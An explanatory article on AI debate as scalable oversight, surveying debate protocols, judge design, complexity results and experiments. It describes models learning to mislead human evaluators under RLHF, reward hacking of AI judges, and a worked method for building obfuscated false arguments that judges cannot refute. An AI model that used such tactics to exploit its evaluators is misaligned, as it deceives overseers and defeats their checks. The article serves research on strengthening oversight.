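# AI Debate as Scalable Oversight and the Role of Human Judges

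## What is debate for, and what does the judge do?

In AI debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided.

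Such methods are needed because of the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Most providers depend heavily on this technique, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward instead, which saves human labour and works for almost any task. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgment still enters at every stage, since people select training data, express preferences, audit finished systems and monitor them in use.

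Those judgments fail when the work is too hard to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but evaluators accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. More time would probably have helped, since people without a time limit can answer the same passage questions. Time alone helps less with the example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), where an AI agent completes a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences that even an expert would struggle to judge directly.

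The volume of work to check is a separate problem, and software companies already have it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many changes. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, so there is no sign here that the code got worse.

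Debate is mainly meant for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* while all three worked at OpenAI. Christiano had been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones, and Irving described debate as a variant of that scheme in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. The proposal also drew on self-play, in which programs had learned Go and chess by playing against themselves. Language models were then too weak to argue, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, with two programs revealing a few pixels to a third. Later experiments used ordinary language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University asked experienced student debaters to argue before human judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues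 (2024), a group that included researchers from Anthropic and University College London, replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind widened the range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, calls for more tests of debate with human participants.

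### One debate, from question to reward

Suppose a city official has to find out whether a 300-page engineering report supports the claim that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries all winter, but has no time to read the report. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, have the full text. Alice argues that the report supports the claim, and Bob argues that it does not.

Under the rules Michael and colleagues used, the official first writes down a starting estimate, say 50% for each side. Alice and Bob then write their opening statements simultaneously, so that neither can tailor an opening to the other's. Alice quotes the engineers' account of a successful load test at 44 tonnes. Bob quotes an appendix to show that the test took place in July and that the bearings stiffen in frost. The official asks for another round, and they now take turns. Alice finds a table that rates the bearings down to minus 20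 degrees. Bob quotes the table's footnote, which limits the rating to new bearings, and the bridge's bearings are thirty years old. The official now puts 80% on Bob's answer and ends the debate.

The judge relies heavily on quotations. In both the New York University experiments and those of Khan and colleagues, software checked each quoted passage against the source and marked the genuine ones for the judge. A debater could still quote selectively or misread a passage, but could not pass off an invented quotation as a verified one. Length limits kept the judge dependent on what the debaters chose to quote. In the New York University experiments, each debater had 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of a typical source text.

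Each debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer. Bob gets log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32, and Alice gets log₂ 0.2, or about −2.32. The judge's score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the *correct* answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. With one extra round, the judge scores −0.37 if Bob was right and −2.37 if Bob was misleading. The judge gets the best average score by reporting honest probabilities, and the small deduction represents the limits on a real judge's time.

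The debaters' scores depend on what the judge believes, and only the judge's score depends on the truth. Experimenters can compute the judge's score only because they chose questions with known answers. Debate therefore rewards honesty only to the extent that true answers are easier to defend than false ones before this particular judge. Irving and colleagues state this condition as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

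The format of the debate varies between studies. Khan and colleagues had the debaters write simultaneously in every round, which removes any advantage of speaking last. Most experiments assign the sides, whereas in the original proposal each debater picks its own answer and the two may agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a form closer to that proposal. One model proposes a solution, and a critic (an AI that looks for faults in another AI's answer) says whether it agrees and why.

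Elasky and colleagues note that much research uses "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models exchange answers, discuss them and take a majority vote. The aim is to make the group's answer more accurate. The models do not have to convince anyone less capable, and none is rewarded for exposing another's mistake, so an error they all share can go uncorrected. Success at this procedure is poor evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise a strong system.

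### What to compare a debate with

To tell whether debates help, researchers measure the unaided baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when answering the question directly, without AI arguments. If judges answer 80% of questions correctly after reading debates but would have reached 80% with no help, the debates did not improve their accuracy.

Now suppose judges score 50% unaided, thirty points lower than with debate. Perhaps they only needed to talk to one well-informed AI, without an opponent. Consultancy, a protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced, tests for this. A single AI tries to convince the judge of an answer that is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge saw as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person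 who cannot tell true from false ends up rewarding whatever sounds true.

Comparing debate only with consultancy, or only with an unaided judge, makes it look better than it is. In half of consultancy sessions, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating consultancy therefore shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one at random. Kenton and colleagues concede the same about their own 2024 results. An unaided judge is easy to beat when the debaters have a document the judge has never seen, because almost any genuine quotation from it will help. For such tasks, it is useful to also report the accuracy of a judge who reads the whole document, as a rough ceiling.

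One way to make consultancy a stronger baseline for debate is to let the consultant choose which answer to defend. This open consultancy resembles ordinary use of a chatbot. But current models are right about most test questions, so a judge who believes everything they say will look accurate without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 using natural logarithms. The gain is zero for a judge who always believes the AI, because that judge gives true and false answers the same probability.

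Experiments also have to account for what the judge already believes. The New York team chose questions about obscure science-fiction stories, and in 91% of debates the judges' initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. This let them count both the judges whom debate corrected and those it misled.

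### Knowing more and thinking better

A judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. In an information gap, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. The official with the unread bridge report faces this gap, and most of it would close if the official had the report and a free week to read it. In a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. The official would face this gap if they had read every page but could not follow the structural calculations.

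In 2018, AI surpassed people on few tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed replacing the capability gap between debaters and judge with an information gap, created by hiding something from the judge. This is convenient because experimenters can impose an information gap on any judge, however able. But it also gives the debaters an easy way to help, which is to find the right passage and quote it. With a capability gap, there is no hidden passage to quote. The debater has to turn reasoning that the judge cannot follow into steps that the judge can check, which is much harder.

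Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that very capable AI would also surpass people in mathematics, logic and other skills, and they added tasks in which a weaker judge model saw everything the debaters saw. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried another difference by giving only the debaters a calculator. Real cases will mix these differences. Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, looked ahead to graduate-level science questions that clever outsiders fail to answer even with half an hour and a search engine, because the answers require difficult concepts and know-how that nobody writes down. The question Irving raised with Quanta Magazine, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?", is a good one to ask about any debate experiment.

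### A reward for training, or help with a decision

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method. Developers run many debates and use the verdicts as rewards, which push the model towards arguments that hold up against rebuttal. After training, the model can answer without a debate, and Irving and colleagues hoped it would answer as though an opponent were about to respond. People can judge some of the training debates, and a model can learn to predict their verdicts on the rest. This is the proposal's main way of handling more debates than people can judge.

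A recent version of debate from Google DeepMind has no human judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker AI judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The criticism was meant to make it harder for the model to reward hack, which means raising its reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

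The second use of debate is to help an official who has to make a decision now and reads a debate before making it. Few people today have a debate to read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual situation as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy.

The two uses put different demands on the judge. Over thousands of training debates, random mistakes partly cancel out, but a systematic one does lasting damage because the model learns to provoke it. Accepting a wrong answer is also worse in training than rejecting a right one. It teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns reward, as Elasky and colleagues note, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The official, by contrast, has one verdict to get right, and closing a sound bridge may be expensive too.

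Most experiments so far fit the second use better than the first. In them, researchers instruct finished models to debate, whereas the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters trained against the judge's verdicts until their strategies settle. Kenton and colleagues also worry that instructed debaters may be unusually bad at defending a falsehood, because developers have already trained them to be honest.

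### AI models in the judge's seat

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use a weaker model as the judge instead. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of paid human time for their study. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models.

Sometimes that model is the judge the developers intend to use. In RLAIF an AI gives the verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that each generation of models could naturally help train the next. In that case, an experiment with an AI judge tests the real arrangement, at least on a small scale. In other experiments the weak model stands in for a person, on the analogy that it is to the strong model as people will be to some future system. For the analogy to hold, a size difference between two models has to resemble the difference between a human mind and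 a machine that surpasses it. The weak model also has to make roughly the same mistakes as a person and learn from an argument about as well as a person would.

In his 2023 slides, Bowman thought AI judges were likely to be a good proxy for people during training. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues suspected that their AI judges were handicapped because models get a lot of practice answering questions and probably much less weighing two opposing arguments. When Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge in 2026, people became more accurate after reading debates, but most of the weaker AI judges did not. A disappointing result with an AI judge may therefore understate how much debate can help people, and a good result may not carry over to them.

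## Why might a weak judge be able to decide between stronger debaters?

According to the argument for debate, a debater with a false answer must defend it against every challenge, and each defence must be consistent with everything else the judge can find out. The opponent only needs to expose one inconsistency. A judge who can recognise it may not need to follow the rest of the debate.

Irving and colleagues played a small version of this on a website, where two people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that protects his last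 one and fits the same picture. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, though they only played it informally.

Debates about reasons can narrow in the same way. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and the weather in February. The debate leaves these out, because a debater with a stronger objection would have used it. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot assess a single move can still count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

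For debate to work, the judge has to follow an unusual rule and decide against a debater once a single flaw in their argument is exposed. In debating competitions, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Here, if Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, Bob should lose even if Alice never answers the moving one. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find this unintuitive.

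The claim also covers only lies that somebody is trying to refute. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, probability and logic questions with a single AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own first answer. Any advantage honesty has in a debate must therefore come largely from having an opponent.

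### What a quick judge can decide

To see how far the idea could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. The running time of such a program grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If the question doubles in length, a cubic-time program takes eight times as long. An exponential-time program might take twice as long for every symbol added, which soon makes it too slow to use.

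PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a turn limit. The number of possible games is enormous, but a computer can go through them one at a time and reuse the same memory. Irving and colleagues showed that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who can reach the right answer by judging a debate between optimal debaters.

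The extra power comes from the alternating turns. With only one AI, the judge can check a solution x that the AI proposes, so the AI succeeds if some x passes the check. With an opponent, Alice needs an x that passes whatever Bob replies:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's program. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀, and debates can decide every problem in PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

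Counting prime numbers illustrates what the debaters do. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, starts from the false claim that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. If Alice makes this claim, she has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. These add up to nine, so the judge has nothing to object to yet. Bob knows that there are only four primes up to 10, so he points to that half. Alice splits it into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob points to the second part. After a few more splits, Alice is left claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 9 by 3.

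If a total is false, at least one of its halves is false too, so an honest Bob can always point to a false half. A debate about the number of primes up to a 300-digit number would need about a thousand splits. The judge would do some addition and test whether one number is prime, although no computer could ever check every number in the range. But Bob has to know the true counts, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that only the judge has to be quick.

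A single AI can also convince a quick judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, using a cleverer exchange. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this result fails when the judging relies on human opinions that nobody can write as a program, and that competition between two AIs avoids this problem.

### Six pixels of a digit

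In a 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained a judge program to recognise a digit from six inked pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one program named the true digit and another named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. The honest program won on 88.9% of images, even though the dishonest program could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% with debate.

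The liar had to name its digit before revealing any pixels. When it could instead win if the judge made any mistake, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The setting also favored honesty because neither program could lie about a pixel. The comparison was with random pixels, so part of the gain may come from the honest program choosing informative ones.

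*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the digit game mathematically and finds that debate may fail badly when debaters can only reveal basic facts. Suppose the question is whether all ten bolts in a bridge joint are sound, and they are. Each debater has time to show the judge only five facts, and the judge starts out giving each bolt a 50% chance of being sound. The honest debater shows five sound bolts, and the dishonest debater shows only irrelevant facts about the paint. The judge hasn't seen the other five bolts, and so puts the chance that all ten are sound at 1 in 32, or about 3%.

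In an ordinary conversation, the honest debater could do much better by saying that all ten bolts are sound and challenging the opponent to name a bad one. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims, which commit a debater to many facts at once, are critical to debate's success.

### Twenty-three bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol on this move and measures how much the judge must read. The measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate combined, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The full debate can be much longer than the part the judge reads.

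In their cross-examination protocol, one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to one faulty step. We can picture the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The debaters and the judge all know how the circuit is wired.

Take a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, which is 2²⁰. Alice writes down the output of every gate, over a million bits in all. Bob disputes her final answer and names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. It takes 20 bits to pick out one gate among 2²⁰, so the judge reads those 20 bits and goes to that gate. The judge then reads three more bits, which are the gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave. If it is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1, she loses. If she wrote 0, Bob's accusation is false and he loses. The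 total is

log₂(1,048,576) + 3 = 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, the first error in her figures must be at a gate with correct inputs and an incorrect output. Bob can always point to that gate, but if all her figures are right, there is no error for him to point to.

Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit, so a circuit with a trillion gates needs 43 bits. The number stays this small only because Alice writes everything down before Bob chooses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a protocol in which the debaters trace the disputed answer back through the circuit layer by layer, while the judge reads every move. If the million-gate circuit has 1,024 layers, the bound for that protocol is 1,025 bits.

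The judge's own reasoning is also a computation, so Alice can write it out and let Bob look for an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to reduce the judge's work in any debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide. They prove that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those it can decide with a number of queries logarithmic in the length of the input, where a query means reading one bit. Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge to use information prepared in advance for each input length. The judge can't manage with many fewer queries. Someone who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, could reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible sequences of readings, so an answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit input takes at least 20 queries.

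Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that a million-bit input requires "around 20 queries" however complex the problem, which is too optimistic because a logarithmic bound can hide a multiplier. If the number of gates is the cube of the input length, their formula gives about 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 queries. The judge would still read very little, but the result is about circuits, and several of its assumptions are doubtful when a person judges steps written as sentences.

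### Finding the flaw

Unlike Bob, who has unlimited computing power and never misses a bad gate, real debaters miss errors. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to find the first wrong step in a mathematical proof, or to confirm that the proof was sound. It was exactly right on 72% of 350 olympiad problems and 75% of 200 university-level ones. A system that split the proofs into smaller steps and checked some of them with the proof checker Lean raised this to 81% and 85%. Debaters might do better than these figures suggest, since newer models are stronger and cross-examination requires finding any wrong step, not necessarily the first. But few subjects have steps as clear as those of mathematics.

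Human debaters had trouble with much shorter arguments. Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their case. Even "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour did not decide reliably. Barnes and colleagues then limited each round to one disputed claim, which made it harder to change the subject. This change did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that the honest debater cannot find the false one either. Doubly-efficient debate, a later family of protocols, at least limits the computing power that the honest debater needs.

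A sound argument and one with an undetected flaw look the same to a human judge, because in both cases nobody raises a successful objection. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed, and the opposing debater misses a fifth of the flaws but never makes a false accusation. Then one in six of the arguments that survive will be flawed. A judge would need to know the opponent's miss rate, perhaps from tests with planted errors, before treating the lack of an objection as strong evidence that an argument is sound.

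### Checking one step

Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others that they both accept. Someone with basic mathematical training could check this inference without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

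Ambiguous words make it easy to hide a flaw in an argument. In one of the physics debates, a dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't imply the water spills over. The debater can defend either step by choosing the meaning that makes it true, and a judge who looks at only one step will see nothing wrong.

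Barnes and colleagues responded with a rule they also called cross-examination, though it differs from the later protocol. The honest debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which step is now under attack, so it cannot tailor its definition to the attack. This is feasible with AI debaters, but for human debaters the researchers had to devise substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier point.

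Judges will also get some steps wrong, and debaters can steer them towards those steps. If a judge consistently misjudges one step in a thousand, an honest million-step argument contains about a thousand correct steps that an opponent could successfully attack. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is an attempt by AISI researchers to reduce this weakness.

### Questions without a definite answer

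A circuit outputs either 0 or 1, but a question in words may not have one clear answer, even in physics. Barnes and colleagues had trouble with several promising puzzles because the wording was loose enough that, when they prepared the false side, they found a reasonable case for it.

Many practical questions also require weighing evidence that points both ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of the papers meet both conditions. If the true share is at most half, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in her favour. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her, and repeated debates will soon expose her.

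If Alice says only 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one misreported paper could change the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. This rule is sensible when people have to make a fuzzy judgment about each paper, but it means Alice cannot win with this argument even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim.

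Counting papers also works badly if many of them rely on the same faulty data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the difficulty of combining evidence that is not independent as a reason debate may not work on hard, fuzzy tasks. A human judge could be right to accept each point and still combine them wrongly.

Sometimes nobody can tell which answer is right, so Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If judges are too generous, every debate will end this way and the method becomes useless, though the problem would be obvious from the results. Judges who are too strict will favor debaters who confidently state falsehoods over those who honestly admit doubt, and this mistake could go unnoticed.

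### Playing well enough

The theorems describe debaters who play as well as possible, but they differ in how much this requires of the honest debater. In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the honest debater can follow the same method whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol for the same class of problems guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and finding that reply might require knowing the strategy in detail.

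Actual training may not lead to either kind of play. Irving and colleagues worried that training could go in cycles. Once both debaters learned to be honest, they would no longer encounter lies and might forget how to expose them, so either one could start winning by lying again. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, convincing a judge of the true solution seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

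Under cross-examination, Alice also loses if Bob finds any faulty step, even if it was an honest mistake and her final answer is right. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people graded AI solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. More than half of the steps by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Current models do better, but even with a one-in-a-million chance of a slip at each of 1,048,576 steps, an honest debater would make at least one slip about 65% of the time. A human judge who rules against Alice because of such a slip has learned that she made a mistake, but not whether Bob's answer is right.

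Judges can look for signs that a debate is unreliable, even though they cannot see directly whether the debaters are playing well. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If it still swings with each new statement at the end, the debate has not settled the question. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order. If that changes the result much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

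## What if the false argument is too long or tangled to refute?

According to the theory, an honest debater wins by pointing to the flaw in the opponent's argument. In one of the physics debates at OpenAI, Beth Barnes couldn't do this, even though she was playing both sides. The question was how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes and colleagues write that the honest side was pretty sure this was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

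Perhaps the judge could have decided that perpetual motion was the more convincing point. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments about a subject they don't understand, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Judges hired online were often inattentive, so the researchers accepted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported that none of the researchers' rule changes had stopped obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

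### One false claim among a thousand

Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a certain alloy will crack within a year. She looks for a statement that nobody in the debate can check and that is about 50% likely to be true, such as that the alloy contains traces of sulphur. She then makes two claims:

1. The alloy contains sulphur.
2. If the alloy contains sulphur, it will crack within a year.

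Together they imply her conclusion. If there is no sulphur, claim 1 is false. If there is sulphur, claim 2 is false, because the alloy won't crack. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the claims is false. Bob may know that the alloy won't crack, but he can't say which claim to attack.

Alice can split each claim again with another statement that nobody can check. Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of the final claims is false however often she does this. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, so each is 99.9% likely to be true.

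If the judge has time to check ten of them at random, the chance of finding the false one is 10/1,024, or about 1%. The judge would need 512 checks for an even chance. After twenty rounds there are over a million claims, and ten checks would find the false one in about one of every 100,000 debates. Letting Bob choose doesn't help, because he has to guess which half contains the error each time the debate narrows.

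Finding no false claims in a small sample also barely changes how likely the argument is to contain one. If the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that all 1,024 claims are true and a 50% chance that one is false, checking ten claims and finding them all true lowers the probability of a false claim only to 49.8%.

In the physics debates, the dishonest debater used a looser method. They picked a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it was wrong, then argued for it as an honest debater would. After repeating this many times, they were either defending a true claim or had collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

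### Honest arguments can look the same

Honest arguments are often long and depend on every step holding, so a judge who distrusts arguments of this kind will often distrust honest ones too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, they had around 30 statements before they were halfway through. At the end points, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement, which is hard for someone who finds the subject confusing.

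Sometimes an argument's structure does show that it is misleading. RSA-2048 is a very large number published as a code-breaking challenge, and nobody has factored it. Quick tests show that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can say that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, and the honest debater won't know which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this to fool anyone, because the honest debater can explain that factoring is far harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind a quick test. They saw no comparable clue in the physics arguments.

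The problem arises partly because experts often know things for reasons they can't pass on. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may see at once that an approach is wrong. But to convince a layperson, they have to build a long argument out of simple steps, which may not resemble the reasoning that led them to the answer. They may be no better than anyone else at finding errors in that kind of argument.

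Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. That means the argument must be either short or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. If an argument of 1,024 steps fails only when at least a tenth of them are false, ten random checks will find a false step in a failed argument about 65% of the time.

### Writing everything down

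One response is to make the debater write out the entire argument, as with the million-gate circuit, in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced this approach, called doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. Earlier theorems, including the one about PSPACE, let the honest debater use unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, if solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most about T × log T operations, which for a million steps is some 20 million, times a constant. This is enough to win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, and people again judge only the disputed step.

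Human judgments vary, and the protocol allows for this. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. It must predict what share of people, say three-quarters, would agree that the study is flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study. The AI wins if the share of raters who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

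This works only if the final answer doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the condition with a number K. If the probability of each human judgment changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and does not depend on the argument's length. For a million-step argument, the method therefore saves work only if K is well below 1,000. Even with K = 1, the published protocol draws roughly 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one disputed step, because the constants in the proof are so large. Such constants are usually loose, so a working version might need far fewer samples.

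The bigger difficulty is writing the argument out. For a large software change, the AI would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, points out that a version of the argument that a person can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Debaters then have to go back to splitting claims and exploring a few branches, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again. When the full argument is short enough to write out, Barnes and Christiano suggest that developers might not need a debate, since they could train a model to imitate a human checker and run it over every step. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also studies doubly-efficient protocols without an opponent, in which a single AI has to convince the judge.

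### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer expect the honest debater to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is. It is then up to Alice to find a mistake in Bob's estimates. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, say with "yes", and Bob gives his probability that "yes" is correct. A random draw turns his estimate into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
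2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She also splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim, taking into account how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim using Bob's estimates, and works out whether the main claim follows. If Bob gave the main claim 30% but his new estimates imply 90%, Alice gains 0.6 on average by having said "too low", and Bob loses the same amount.
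5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the main claim. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. If Bob lies for several rounds and is then caught, his loss outweighs everything he gained before.

Now suppose Alice lies, and gives an argument with 100 subclaims of which exactly one is false. Neither of them knows which one. Bob gives the main claim 0% and each subclaim 99%, adding that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from them. She then picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low. If a person judges it straight away, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99:

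0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying "too high." She could gain only if she knew which subclaim was false, and then her challenge would lead the judge straight to the flaw. If Bob had been required to name the false subclaim instead, Alice would have won 99 debates out of 100.

Code reviewers already work a bit like this. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a huge, untested function can still say it probably has one and ask for tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce estimates that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth.

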